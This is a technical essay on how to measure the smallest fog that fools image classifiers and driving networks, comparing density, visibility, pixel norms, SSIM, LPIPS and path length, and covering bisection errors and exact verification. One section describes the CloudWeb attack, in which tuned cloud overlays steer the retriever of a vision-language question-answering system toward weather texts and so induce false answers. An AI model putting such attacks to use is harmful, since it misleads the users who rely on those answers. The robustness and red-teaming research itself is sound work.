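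Suppose the fog is so thick that people answer "80" too. The sign is still a 30 sign, so the answer is wrong, and a car that acts on it is dangerous. But the fog may have hidden the gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8, leaving a picture that fits both signs equally well. The best guess then depends on how common each sign is. If 80 signs are three times as common as 30 signs on that road, "80" is right for three in four such pictures, and even an ideal classifier would get this sign wrong.

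An ideal classifier, however, would give "80" a probability of only about 75%, and a classifier that gave it 99% would be at fault even though people make the same mistake. Fooling thresholds don't measure this overconfidence because they depend only on the top label. A classifier that must choose among speed signs also cannot answer "can't tell", and at a density of 1 its choice shows only which label it gives a blank image. It seems reasonable to count a threshold as a fault only if most people still read the picture at that threshold correctly, and to judge the classifier's confidence separately in thicker fog.

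### A steering angle that should stay the same

Machiraju and Balasubramanian argue that people expect the same steering angle in fog as in clear air. *DeepTest* (2017), a method for testing driving networks on altered pictures, relies on the same expectation. Software testers call it a metamorphic relation: a rule that links the outputs for two related inputs, useful when nobody can specify the correct output for each input. But there is usually no single correct angle, since a car can safely take a bend in slightly different ways. *DeepTest* therefore allows some error:

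(human driver's angle − network's angle in fog)² ≤ λ × the network's mean squared error on clear pictures

A larger λ means fewer false alarms but more missed errors. Oddly, the rule is more lenient with worse networks. In the study, the Epoch network had a mean squared error of 0.10 and the Rambo network 0.05, so with the same λ, Epoch's angle could be 1.4 times as far off as Rambo's before it counted as a failure. The smallest amount of fog that counts as causing a steering error therefore depends on λ as well as on the network.

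A careful driver slows down in fog, so an unchanged speed output is an error. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) gives the example of a relation that requires a driving system to slow down when fog or rain reduces visibility. *AutoMT* (2025) uses a language model to turn traffic rules into similar expectations, such as slowing down for a red light. If one network controls both steering and speed, the same fog should change its speed output but not its steering output.

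The scattering law helps explain the difference. Fog that leaves the nearby road clear enough to steer by can hide an obstacle 100 m ahead, so the driver slows down in case one is there.

A car in fog should be able to stop within the distance it can see. This physical rule is a better standard than how much people slow down. Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012), in *Foggy perception slows us down*, asked ten people to drive a simulator at set target speeds. They averaged 67.9 km/h in clear air and 53.1 km/h in fog. Since the targets were the same, the difference reflects how fast the drivers felt they were going, not caution. The slowing was a surprise because, as Culham (2012) explains in *New ideas on how drivers perceive speed emerge from the fog*, a widely accepted view had been that drivers underestimate their speed in fog and so drive faster.

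### A model that answers "fog"

Some models describe pictures in free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. If someone asks such a model what a picture shows, "fog" can be a correct answer for the foggy version but not the clear one, so a changed answer is not necessarily an error.

This distinction matters for the systems that Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied in *From Clouds to Hallucinations*, which answer questions about satellite and aerial photographs in two stages. A retriever compares the photograph with a large collection of texts and picks the closest matches. A second model then answers from both the photograph and those texts. Their attack, CloudWeb, draws cloud and haze over the photograph and tunes five settings, such as opacity and edge softness, so that the retriever ranks texts about weather highest. With one retriever, GeoRSCLIP, the attack raised the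 share of 700 queries with a weather text among the five closest matches from 0.71% to 43.29%. Similar clouds without the tuning raised it to 16.43%.

Han and colleagues then examined the final answers to the 303 queries on which this had worked. For Qwen2.5-VL, the worst affected of six answering models, 61% of the answers counted as "weather hallucination". The researchers had a language model judge the answers and told it to count any weather content that the clear picture's texts and answer did not support. This rule is questionable because the altered pictures do contain clouds, though only drawn ones. After the attack, one model described a picture as "light green farmland with two crossroads and clouds over it". The rule would count that as a hallucination, but it is a fair description of the altered picture.

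Other answers look like real errors. Four of the six models mentioned a pond in the same farmland, though none had mentioned one for the clear picture. The pond probably came from the retrieved texts. Asked to count the buildings in another photograph, Qwen2.5-VL described numerous buildings in the clear version and reported none in the cloudy one. The true count is the same in both, and how to judge its answer depends on whether the buildings are still visible through the clouds. If they aren't, LLaVA-1.6 gave the best reply, which was that the image did not provide enough information. For a third photograph, apparently of aircraft on tarmac, three models changed their answer from "meadow" to "airplane" when clouds were added, so the attack seems to have corrected them.

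The 61% may therefore include accurate descriptions as well as errors. A cleaner test would ask about the scene and the weather separately, and count only changed answers about the scene. The results are also more informative about cloud than about fog. When Han and colleagues tuned the pattern to bring up texts about fog and haze, the best result across five retrievers was 4.14% of queries, compared with 37.43% for cloud. Of 30 people who inspected one altered picture, 21 thought the weather pattern was artificial.

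### Whether the smallest fog matters without an attacker

A real error may still have little practical importance. Gilmer and colleagues make this objection to research on small perturbations in general, most of which assumes an attacker who receives a random picture and may change it only slightly, as measured by a pixel norm. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. People who stream boxing matches illegally crop the picture or film a television screen to evade copyright filters, and their viewers tolerate the altered picture.

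Part of this objection doesn't apply to fog, because nobody expects fog to be invisible. The point about size still applies, since an attacker with a fog machine has no reason to use the least fog that works. Such an attacker usually has easier options too.

The best reply is that fog can cause errors without an adversary. Gilmer and colleagues themselves note that self-driving cars must cope with stop signs that blow over in the wind and with junctions where the sign is missing, and fog is another such hazard. The minimal perturbation is then a safety margin. It is the thinnest fog in which the system fails, and engineers can convert it into a visibility and compare that with local weather records. Unlike a fallen sign, fog affects every sign on the road and every frame from the camera, so the car can't count on the next frame to correct the error.

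This reply works well for uniform fog of a given colour, where any fog of the threshold density will cause the failure. It works less well for patterns that a search has tuned, because real fog is not tuned to cause errors. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records a million in about nine hours, so a fleet of cars will meet patterns that occur once in a million foggy frames. But if an error requires 100 independent settings each to fall in the right half of its range, the chance is one in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰, and no fleet will ever meet that pattern. A minimum found by tuning thousands of settings is still a fact about the classifier, but it matters for road safety only if real fog produces similar patterns.

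## How the size of a fog change is measured

The simplest way to measure a fog change is to state the fog's physical settings, such as its density. Other measures are how far the fog moves the pixel values, how similar the foggy picture looks to the clear one, and the length of a path between the two through pictures with intermediate fog. If only the density can vary, most of these measures give the same smallest fog that fools the model. If the fog's colour can vary too, the smallest such fog may depend on the measure.

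### Density, optical depth and visibility

Density describes a picture, while visibility describes the weather. For uniform haze, the distance d to the object links the two:

V = 2.996 × d / (−ln(1 − ε))

One of the *DeepCert* networks misclassified a sign at a fog density of 0.623, for which −ln(1 − 0.623) is 0.976. If the sign is 50 m away, the scattering coefficient is 0.976/50, or about 0.0195 per metre, and the visibility is about 154 m. The same density for a sign 20 m away gives a visibility of about 61 m.

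The two scales can therefore rank failures differently. Suppose a network misreads a sign 20 m away once the density reaches 0.623 and another sign 50 m away once it reaches 0.7. The distant sign has the higher density threshold, but the network misreads it once visibility drops to 124 m, in much thinner fog than it takes to misread the near one.

The optical depth, βd, equals −ln(1 − ε). It doubles when the fog's scattering coefficient β doubles, whereas the density ε levels off as it approaches 1. Raising the density from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.105 to the optical depth, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.69, more than six times as much.

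Averages over many pictures depend on which of these scales is used. Suppose network A starts to misread two equally distant signs at a density of 0.5 each, while network B starts to misread them at 0.1 and 0.85. Network A has the higher mean density (0.5 against 0.475), but network B has the higher mean optical depth (1.00 against 0.69), so either could be called more robust. Reporting the share of signs whose thresholds lie above a stated density is safer, because converting that density into an optical depth or a visibility doesn't change which signs are counted.

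### Pixel norms

Uniform haze of density ε changes each pixel value x by ε(C − x), where C is the fog's colour. Any pixel norm of the change is therefore ε times the same norm of C − x, so it grows in proportion to the density.

The Euclidean length of a change also grows with the number of pixels, so it is convenient to divide it by the square root of that number. The result is the root-mean-square (RMS) change. For a grey patch with mean brightness μ and standard deviation σ, it is

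RMS change = ε × √((C − μ)² + σ²)

The term (C − μ)² comes from the shift in the patch's average brightness, and σ² comes from the loss of contrast. In white fog, the shift usually dominates. If μ is 0.4, σ is 0.2 and C is 1, the shift accounts for 90% of the squared change. A pixel norm therefore mostly measures how much paler the picture has become, although a sign becomes hard to read because of the loss of contrast.

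### Structural similarity

SSIM separates brightness from contrast. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, give its full definition as a product of three factors. For two grey images x and y, they are:

brightness = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)

contrast = (2σₓσᵧ + c₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)

structure = (covₓᵧ + c₃) / (σₓσᵧ + c₃)

Here μ and σ are each image's mean and standard deviation. The covariance, covₓᵧ, is high when the same pixels are bright in both images. The small constants prevent division by values near zero. For pixel values from 0 to 1, the usual choices are c₁ = 0.0001, c₂ = 0.0009 and c₃ = c₂/2. With these, the last two factors combine and the formula becomes

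SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)] × [(2covₓᵧ + c₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

For colour pictures, Hameed and György average the result over the red, green and blue channels. Most software also computes SSIM in a small window around each pixel and averages over the windows, so a change in one corner affects only nearby windows.

Now add uniform haze to a patch with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Haze multiplies every pixel by 1 − ε and adds εC, which gives:

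- new mean: μ′ = (1 − ε)μ + εC
- new standard deviation: (1 − ε)σ
- covariance with the clear patch: (1 − ε)σ²

The covariance equals the product of the two standard deviations, so the structure factor is exactly 1. Uniform haze lowers SSIM only through brightness and contrast:

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + c₁) / (μ² + μ′² + c₁)] × [(2(1 − ε)σ² + c₂) / ((1 + (1 − ε)²)σ² + c₂)]

### Why the measures agree when only density varies

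Each bracket in this formula equals 1 minus a fraction:

brightness: 1 − (μ′ − μ)² / (μ² + μ′² + c₁)

contrast: 1 − ε²σ² / ((1 + (1 − ε)²)σ² + c₂)

As the density rises, the numerator of the contrast fraction grows and its denominator shrinks, so the contrast bracket falls. Pale fog raises both the numerator and the denominator of the brightness fraction, but the numerator grows proportionally faster, so the brightness bracket falls as well. If the fog exactly matches the patch's mean, the brightness bracket stays at 1. SSIM therefore falls steadily as the fog thickens, while every pixel norm rises. The table shows both for a patch with μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.2.

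| Density | White fog (1.0): RMS change | White fog: SSIM | Grey fog (0.4): RMS change | Grey fog: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

If the fog's colour is fixed, the smallest fog that fools the classifier on a given picture is the least dense one that does. The resulting image is the same whether size is measured by density, visibility, pixel norms or SSIM, so finding it doesn't require choosing between them.

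This agreement holds only within a single picture, because white fog changes a dark picture more than a pale one at the same density. A picture with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1 changes by an RMS of 0.32 at a density of 0.4, while one with mean 0.8 and the same standard deviation changes by only 0.13 at a density of 0.6. If these are the lowest densities that fool the model, the pale picture is more robust by density and the dark one is more robust by RMS change.

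### When the fog's colour can vary

Suppose a white fog with a density of 0.3 and a grey fog with a density of 0.5 both fool the classifier on the same picture, and a search must return the smaller one. In the table, the white fog has an RMS change of 0.19 and an SSIM of 0.88, while the grey fog has an RMS change of 0.10 and an SSIM of 0.80. The grey fog is smaller by RMS change, but the white fog is smaller by SSIM and by density.

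Suppose half the pixels in the patch are 0.2 and the other half are 0.6, which gives the required mean and standard deviation. White fog changes these values to 0.44 and 0.72, which makes both much brighter but narrows the gap between them only from 0.40 to 0.28. Grey fog changes them to 0.3 and 0.5, which moves each by only 0.1 but halves the gap to 0.20.

Under the pixel norm, fog that hides the whole picture can count as a smaller change than fog that leaves most of the contrast. At a density of 1, the grey fog turns the patch a uniform grey, at an RMS distance of 0.20 from the clear patch. White fog passes that distance at a density of about 0.32, when the patch still has more than two-thirds of its contrast. A search that minimises RMS change and can vary the fog's colour therefore tends to select fog that matches the picture's average brightness, even if that fog hides almost everything.

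Fog with a brightness of 0.4 is darker than the daytime averages of about 0.64 and 0.85 that Mohamed and Huang found in photographs of real fog. Restricting the colour to realistic values makes the disagreement between RMS and SSIM smaller but doesn't remove it. For the same patch, fog of brightness 0.85 at a density of 0.3 gives an RMS change of 0.148 and an SSIM of 0.90, while fog of brightness 0.64 at a density of 0.45 gives an RMS change of 0.141 and an SSIM of 0.82. The first fog is the larger change by RMS but the smaller one by SSIM.

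SSIM's brightness factor depends on the ratio of mean brightness before and after the fog, so white fog lowers it much more on dark surfaces than on pale ones. At a density of 0.3, white fog lowers the factor to 0.50 on a dark coat with a mean brightness of 0.1, but only to 0.99 on a pale wall with a mean of 0.7, although both surfaces keep 70% of their contrast. In a picture with many dark areas, SSIM can therefore make thin white fog look like a drastic change.

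Visual information fidelity (VIF), the scale that Hu and colleagues used for their human limits, doesn't have this problem. It compares how much information about fine detail a noisy visual system could extract from each image, and it ignores uniform shifts in brightness. For uniform haze it therefore depends on density but not on colour, and the white fog in the example is again the smaller change. But VIF doesn't distinguish a picture that has turned white from one that has turned grey, and that difference may affect a network that is sensitive to brightness.

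### LPIPS

LPIPS replaces formulas for brightness and contrast with the internal features of a trained network. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute it as follows:

1. Pass an image through the network and record the activations, the numbers that each layer produces. At each position in a layer, these form a list with one number per channel.
2. Scale each list to a Euclidean length of 1.
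3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its width times its height, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join all the values into one long vector, φ(x).

The distance between two images is then the Euclidean distance between their vectors, ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂. The original LPIPS also applies weights learned from human judgements to the features. Laidlaw and colleagues leave these weights out because the unweighted distance also matches human vision well.

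To test LPIPS, researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge how visible seven types of adversarial change were. LPIPS correlated well with their judgements across all seven, which included spatial distortions, recolouring and changes limited by pixel norms. Recolouring is the most similar of these to fog but, unlike fog, it can leave contrast intact.

The definition of LPIPS does not guarantee that it rises steadily as fog thickens. If fog weakened all the activations at some position by the same factor, step 2 would undo the change and LPIPS would not detect it there. Activations in real networks do not change that uniformly, so LPIPS will usually rise with fog density, but anyone who uses it to find a minimum should check this for each picture.

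The measured distance also depends on which network computes it. Laidlaw and colleagues call an attack "self-bounded" when the classifier under attack also supplies the features, and "externally-bounded" when another network does. Self-bounded distances are poorly suited to comparing classifiers in fog. If a classifier's features change a lot in thin fog, the distance for thin fog is large, so this weakness inflates the measured size of the fog needed to fool the classifier. Using one fixed external network for every classifier avoids this problem.

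### Path length along the surface of transformed images

The measures described so far compare the clear image with the final one and ignore the images in between, which can mislead when a transformation moves objects. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the example of a shape on a plain background. Once the shape no longer overlaps its original position, moving it farther doesn't increase the ℓ2 distance from the original image, so a slight shift can measure as large as a long shift combined with a rotation.

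Their solution is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path from the original to the transformed picture that passes only through transformed versions of the original. For a path with a single setting θ, the length is

length = ∫ ‖dx(θ)/dθ‖₂ dθ

The size of a fog change is the sum of the ℓ2 distances between successive pictures as the fog setting changes in tiny steps. If there are several settings, many paths lead to the same picture, and the shortest path gives the size. Fawzi and Frossard divide this size by the ℓ2 norm of the original picture, find the smallest value at which the classifier's answer changes, and average that value over many pictures to score the classifier.

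They applied the method to shifts, rotations and changes of scale, where the surface of transformed pictures is strongly curved. For uniform haze, though, the geodesic distance is exactly the ℓ2 distance, so it has the same bias towards grey fog. If the colour is fixed, the picture moves in a straight line towards that colour as the density rises, and no path is shorter than a straight line. The same holds if the colour can vary. Any blend of two hazy versions of a picture is itself a hazy version with an intermediate density and colour, so the straight line between them contains only hazy versions of the picture.

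With a depth map, the path curves because thickening fog hides distant objects before near ones. Suppose white fog thickens until it hides two black points, one 10 m away and the other 100 m away. Each point's brightness goes from 0 to 1, so the ℓ2 distance is √2, or about 1.41. The path is about 1.75 long, because the far point does most of its brightening before the near one has changed much.

Path length and ℓ2 distance would differ more for a fog bank of fixed thickness that drifts into view from one side. Once the whole bank is inside the frame, the ℓ2 distance from the clear picture changes only with the brightness of whatever the bank covers, while the path keeps getting longer. It is debatable whether further drift makes the change "larger", since the bank hides no more of the scene. Path length reflects how far an object has turned in a rotation, but with fog, the amount hidden usually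 matters more than how the fog got there.

### What people can still recognise

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether two pictures look alike when the pixel norm of their difference is small. They asked 399 people to label small pictures of digits or of animals and vehicles. One group saw the originals, a second saw versions altered to fool a network, and a third saw versions altered by a similar amount to mislead people as well. The table shows how often each group chose the correct label.

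| Size of the change | Originals | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 4% and 5% of pixels changed (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2 distance of 6 (animals and vehicles) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 (animals and vehicles) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

An ℓ2 distance of 6 on these pictures is an RMS change of 0.11, close to the change the grey fog makes at a density of 0.5. Depending on its direction, a change of that size either left people almost as accurate as before or made them get four pictures in ten wrong.

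Images can also look similar when the norm of their difference is large, as slight rotations show. In Sharif and colleagues' examples, the rotated pictures of a dog and a horse were at ℓ2 distances of at least 15.8 from the originals, out of a possible 55.4. White fog at a density of 0.5 would move a picture of that size about as far if the picture's mean and standard deviation matched those in the fog table.

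The study also offers some support for SSIM. In the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ tests, the researchers steered the alterations towards high SSIM for the group in the middle column and low SSIM for the group on the right. At equal pixel distance, people did much better on the high-SSIM pictures. Hameed and György give a similar example with a handwritten 3. Two attacks changed it by almost the same amount in three pixel norms (2.69 and 2.67 in ℓ2), but the version with an SSIM of 0.39 was nearly unrecognisable, while the version with an SSIM of 0.58 was legible.

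But SSIM can also be low for images with the same content and high for images with different content. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of only 0.36 between the horse and its rotated copy. They also swapped the faces of two actors and found an SSIM of 0.95 between one actor's portrait and the version with the other's face. Adding some noise to the same portrait gave a lower score, 0.87, even though it still showed the same person.

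Uniform haze cannot cause either of these failures, because it moves nothing and leaves the structure factor at 1. Patterned fog can cause something like the face swap. Suppose a dense wisp covers the gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8 on a speed sign, lowering SSIM to zero in 3% of the windows and changing nothing elsewhere. The average SSIM is still 0.97, although the fog has hidden the details needed to read the sign.

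Pixel norms did better in a different test. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, altered 12 photographs with six attacks at five strengths each and asked 18 people to rate how visible and annoying the changes were. They then scored various measures on how well they reproduced the order of the 360 ratings, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. A measure called Most Apparent Distortion scored highest, at 0.973. The ℓ2 norm scored 0.958, slightly above SSIM at 0.939 and VIF at 0.932, while the ℓ∞ norm scored lowest, at 0.645.

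Fezza and colleagues conclude that pixel norms are unsuitable, which seems too strong a conclusion about ℓ2. It probably did well because all six attacks add similar, noise-like patterns, so the images differed mainly in how much noise they contained. Similarly, when only the density of fog varies, almost any measure gives the right order. Sharif and colleagues chose changes of equal size but different kinds, and the norm failed. Their test is also more relevant to fog, since they asked whether people could still name the subject, not whether they noticed the change.

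Neither study included fog, and no one seems to have published a test of whether people find white or grey fog harder to see through at equal RMS change or equal SSIM. Grey fog at a density of 0.9 clearly hides far more than white fog at 0.3, whatever the RMS change. For closer pairs, choosing between the measures is still a matter of judgement.

### Equal sizes, unequal effects on networks

Even a measure that matched human vision perfectly wouldn't predict when a network fails. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested programs that search drone photographs for missing people. It added smoke and dust haze with the scattering law and adjusted both so that contrast fell at each of three levels. At the thickest level, smoke and dust left nearly the same contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489) and had similar optical depths (1.39 and 1.43). Yet on one set of photographs, the detector YOLOv11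 found 39.1% of the people in smoke and 5.8% in dust, compared with 89.1% without haze.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani measured the contrast on 20 pictures from a different set, HERIDAL. The gap on HERIDAL was slightly narrower but still large. YOLOv11 found 40.7% of people in smoke and 10.4% in dust. Two other detectors also did worse in dust than in smoke, at every level and on both sets.

The smoke is grey and the dust is brown, their patches vary on different scales, and the dust also includes coarse grain, as if particles were close to the lens. The study doesn't separate these differences, so it cannot show that colour alone is responsible. It does show that a threshold expressed as contrast or optical depth in one kind of haze may not hold in another. Whether contrast is also a poor measure of the haze's size depends on whether people find the dust harder than the smoke by the same margin.

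The same thing happens with measures that compare each picture with its original. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) measured the fog in ImageNet-C along with other kinds of damage. One of their classifiers, DCBM, labels a photograph based on its scores for 2,048 visual concepts. It labeled 70% of clean photographs correctly.

| Change | RMS change | SSIM | DCBM's accuracy |
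|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, mildest level | 0.19 | 0.64 | 56% |
| Fog, severest level | 0.25 | 0.47 | 28% |
| JPEG compression, severest level | 0.06 | 0.71 | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues report pixel change in decibels, and the RMS values here are converted from those figures. By both RMS change and SSIM, the compressed photographs were closer to the originals than those in even the mildest fog, but DCBM made more errors on them than on those in the most severe fog. Within the fog pictures alone, larger measured changes went with lower accuracy. At each of the five levels, the RMS change rose, SSIM fell and accuracy dropped.

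A single number for size can also leave out how a change is spread over the picture. In *AirflowAttack*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) added patterns resembling currents of warm air to infrared photographs, allowing each pixel to change by up to 100 on a scale of 0 to 255. In the pattern they used for illustration, the largest change was about 87.6 and the average was only about 3.4. White haze with the same largest change, on a picture with some black pixels and a mean brightness of 40% of the maximum, would change the average pixel by about 53. The two changes have the same ℓ∞ size, though the haze changes the picture about fifteen times as much on average.

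In their comparison of five infrared attacks, as with white and grey fog, which of two changes is smaller can depend on the measure. Hot and cold blobs had a larger mean pixel change than stripes (0.085 against 0.075) but also a higher SSIM (0.748 against 0.714), which indicates a smaller change.

The choice of measure also affects the study's conclusions. Su and colleagues had a language model score how much each attack damaged another model's answers. Simulated turbulence scored 30.1 and their own attack 18.0. They then divided each score by the mean pixel change, which put their attack ahead by about 50%. Dividing by the loss of SSIM instead would put it ahead by less than 10%.

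### Why a quality score cannot measure closeness

Some image quality scores can be computed without an original image for comparison. The Natural Image Quality Evaluator (NIQE), for example, compares a picture's local statistics with those of a collection of undistorted photographs. A low score means that the picture resembles a typical undistorted photograph. Such scores are appealing for fog research because real foggy photographs rarely come with a clear version.

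Fezza and colleagues distinguish quality, which is how good people think a picture looks, from fidelity, which is how little it differs from a reference. The size of a perturbation concerns fidelity. NIQE is computed without the clear picture, so it doesn't measure how far the foggy one has moved from it. Replacing a sharp photograph of a 30 km/h sign with an equally sharp photograph of an 80 km/h sign might hardly change the score. Subtracting the clear picture's score from the foggy one's doesn't help, because two very different pictures can have the same score. The contrast figures in *AegisBench* have the same limitation, since each describes a hazy picture on its own.

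A score like NIQE may still help to reject fog with visible artefacts, such as pixel noise left over from a search. But it uses clean photographs as its standard, so real thick fog may score worse than fake fog that leaves more detail visible.

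## The fooling threshold along a single density scale

For uniform fog of a fixed colour, the fooling threshold is the lowest density ε at which a picture's margin falls to zero. Nine runs of the network are enough to estimate it for one picture, but the estimate can be badly wrong, and ruling out a large error requires a proof.

### Halving the interval

DeepCert, the method of Paterson and colleagues, estimates the threshold for one picture as follows:

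1. Run the network on the clear picture. If the label is wrong, record a threshold of 0 and stop.
2. Start with the interval of densities from 0 to 1.
3. Add haze at the density halfway along the interval and run the network.
4. If the label is right, keep the upper half of the interval. If it is wrong, keep the lower half.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the interval is narrower than 0.002.

Each test halves the interval, so nine tests are enough (1/2⁹ is about 0.00195).

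For the traffic-sign study, Paterson and colleagues trained six networks to recognize seven classes of German speed sign, from 30 to 120 km/h. Four were plain networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The other two were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. The test set had 4,110 pictures.

| Network | Type | Accuracy on clear signs |
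|---|---|---|
| 1A | Small, plain | 81.6% |
| 1B | Small, plain | 84.7% |
| 2A | Large, plain | 86.8% |
| 2B | Large, plain | 86.6% |
| 3A | Convolutional | 98.8% |
| 3B | Convolutional | 98.4% |

The networks' accuracy ranking changes as the haze thickens. Network 3A is the most accurate on clear signs, but 3B overtakes it at a density of about 0.7. Among the plain networks, 2A is the most accurate on clear signs, but its accuracy falls so quickly that others beat it in even slight haze. The second reversal probably matters more in practice, because slight haze is common, whereas a density of 0.7 for a sign 20 m away means a visibility of about 50 m, which is rare.

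Results also differ between signs in ways the averages don't show. Some pictures of one class fail in thin haze with 3B but not with 3A, while another class is more robust with 3B. Paterson and colleagues suggest that engineers look for what these outliers have in common. They also suggest that a car that can sense haze could switch between networks as the haze thickens.

2B was fairly robust to haze but did poorly on the study's contrast test. This is less surprising given that the contrast formula, (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), exactly removes a mid-grey haze of density ε, so the two tests change an image in opposite directions.

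### When halving goes wrong

Halving relies on the premise that once fog fools the classifier, thicker fog does too. Otherwise, the classifier could be correct at 0.5 but fooled at a lower density, and step 4 discards all densities below 0.5.

Suppose a network mislabels a sign at densities between 0.20 and 0.25, recovers, and mislabels it again above 0.60. The nine tests go like this:

| Test | Density | Label | Interval kept |
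|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Right | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Wrong | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | Wrong | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | Right | 0.5625 to 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.5938 | Right | 0.5938 to 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.6094 | Wrong | 0.5938 to 0.6094 |
| 7 | 0.6016 | Wrong | 0.5938 to 0.6016 |
| 8 | 0.5977 | Right | 0.5977 to 0.6016 |
| 9 | 0.5996 | Right | 0.5996 to 0.6016 |

The search returns 0.60, three times the true threshold of 0.20. If the sign is 20 m away, the network first misreads it when visibility drops to about 270 m, but the search result implies that the network reads the sign correctly down to about 65 m. The narrow final interval doesn't reveal the error, because its width measures only how precisely the search has located one of the densities where the label changes.

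A grid scan tests evenly spaced densities from 0 upwards. In steps of 0.01, it reaches the first wrong label at or just after 0.20, after about 20 runs. Halving the last step three times then narrows the interval to less than 0.002. A scan can miss a run of wrong labels only if the run is narrower than its step. A graphics processor can handle many pictures at once, so even 100 densities per picture take little time, and there isn't much reason to rely on halving alone.

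The failure does occur in practice. Paterson and colleagues found one in their second study, on CIFAR-10, with a small plain network that labelled only about half of clear pictures correctly. Its answers for one picture of a truck changed as follows:

| Density | Label |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Truck |
| 0.0723 | Automobile |
| 0.15 | Automobile |
| 0.18 | Truck |
| 0.2 | Truck |
| 0.365 | Bird |

Halving gave a threshold of 0.365, about five times the true value of 0.0723. A scan in steps of 0.05 would have revealed the error at its second step.

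*Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) describes a software package that includes one-dimensional searches like this for blur and for contrast reduction, which is closely related to haze. However, even a fine scan leaves the densities between its steps untested.

### Proving that a range of densities is safe

Paterson and colleagues closed those gaps with Marabou, a program that decides whether a set of constraints has a solution. To check every density up to a limit p, they gave Marabou four constraints. With xᵢ for the clear value of pixel i and zᵢ for its hazy value, these are:

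- the scores are the network's output for the picture z
- 0 ≤ ε ≤ p
- zᵢ = (1 − ε)xᵢ + εC for every pixel
- some wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one

The density ε is now an unknown in the problem. The clear picture and the fog colour are known, so each hazy pixel is a linear function of ε. A ReLU unit is linear on either side of zero, so Marabou can split the problem into cases according to which units are on and solve linear constraints in each. Any solution includes a density that fools the network, and if no solution exists, the network classifies the picture correctly at every density from 0 to p.

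Halving works properly on this question because the answer can switch from "no" to "yes" only once as p rises. If some density up to 0.3 fools the network, then some density up to 0.4 does too. For the sign in the example, the answer at p = 0.5 is "yes", because the network mislabels the sign at densities between 0.20 and 0.25. The search then moves to lower values of p, and after nine questions it places the threshold between 0.199 and 0.201.

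Paterson and colleagues ran this check on the two small plain sign networks, using the first 30 pictures of one class that the networks labelled correctly. The proved threshold matched the one from ordinary halving for all 30. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because even in a random sample, no failures in 30 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, and these were consecutive pictures from one class. On CIFAR-10, they also checked 30 pictures, and the thresholds matched for all but the truck. They did not check any convolutional networks, so the thresholds of the two most accurate sign networks remain estimates.

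### Exact computation along a line

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a method, ExactLine, for computing a ReLU network's scores at every point along a straight line. As ε rises, the input to each unit in the first layer changes at a constant rate, so a single division gives the density at which it crosses zero and the unit switches on or off. The method cuts the line at all such densities. Between neighbouring cuts, the first layer's outputs also change at a constant rate, so the same calculation works for the second layer and adds more cuts. After the last layer, each score is a linear function of ε on each piece.

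A margin with just two ReLU units produces the sign example:

margin(ε) = 0.4 − 2ε + 4 max(0, ε − 0.225) − 3.5 max(0, ε − 0.4)

The units switch on at 0.225 and 0.4, which cuts the scale into three pieces. The margin at the cuts and the two ends is enough to reconstruct the rest:

| Density | 0 | 0.225 | 0.4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.30 | −0.60 |

Joining these values with straight lines gives zeros at 0.20, 0.25 and 0.60. The first is the fooling threshold. The calculation requires no assumption about what happens as fog thickens, and it gives every range of densities where the label is wrong as well as the threshold.

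The amount of computation depends on the number of pieces. A network with l layers of d ReLU units each can divide a line into on the order of dˡ pieces, but most units never switch along a given line. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the method often takes a few seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. In one experiment, they followed lines between CIFAR10 pictures and a black image, the path that uniform black haze would follow. The lines averaged about 2,600 pieces for the smallest of three convolutional networks and 14,000 for the largest.

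They also compared the exact method with sampling on a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Along a line of possible distances to another aircraft, the exact method found a stretch that the sampled points had missed, where the network advised a strong left turn in the middle of a region where it otherwise advised a weak one. A scan over fog densities can miss a narrow band between two steps in the same way.

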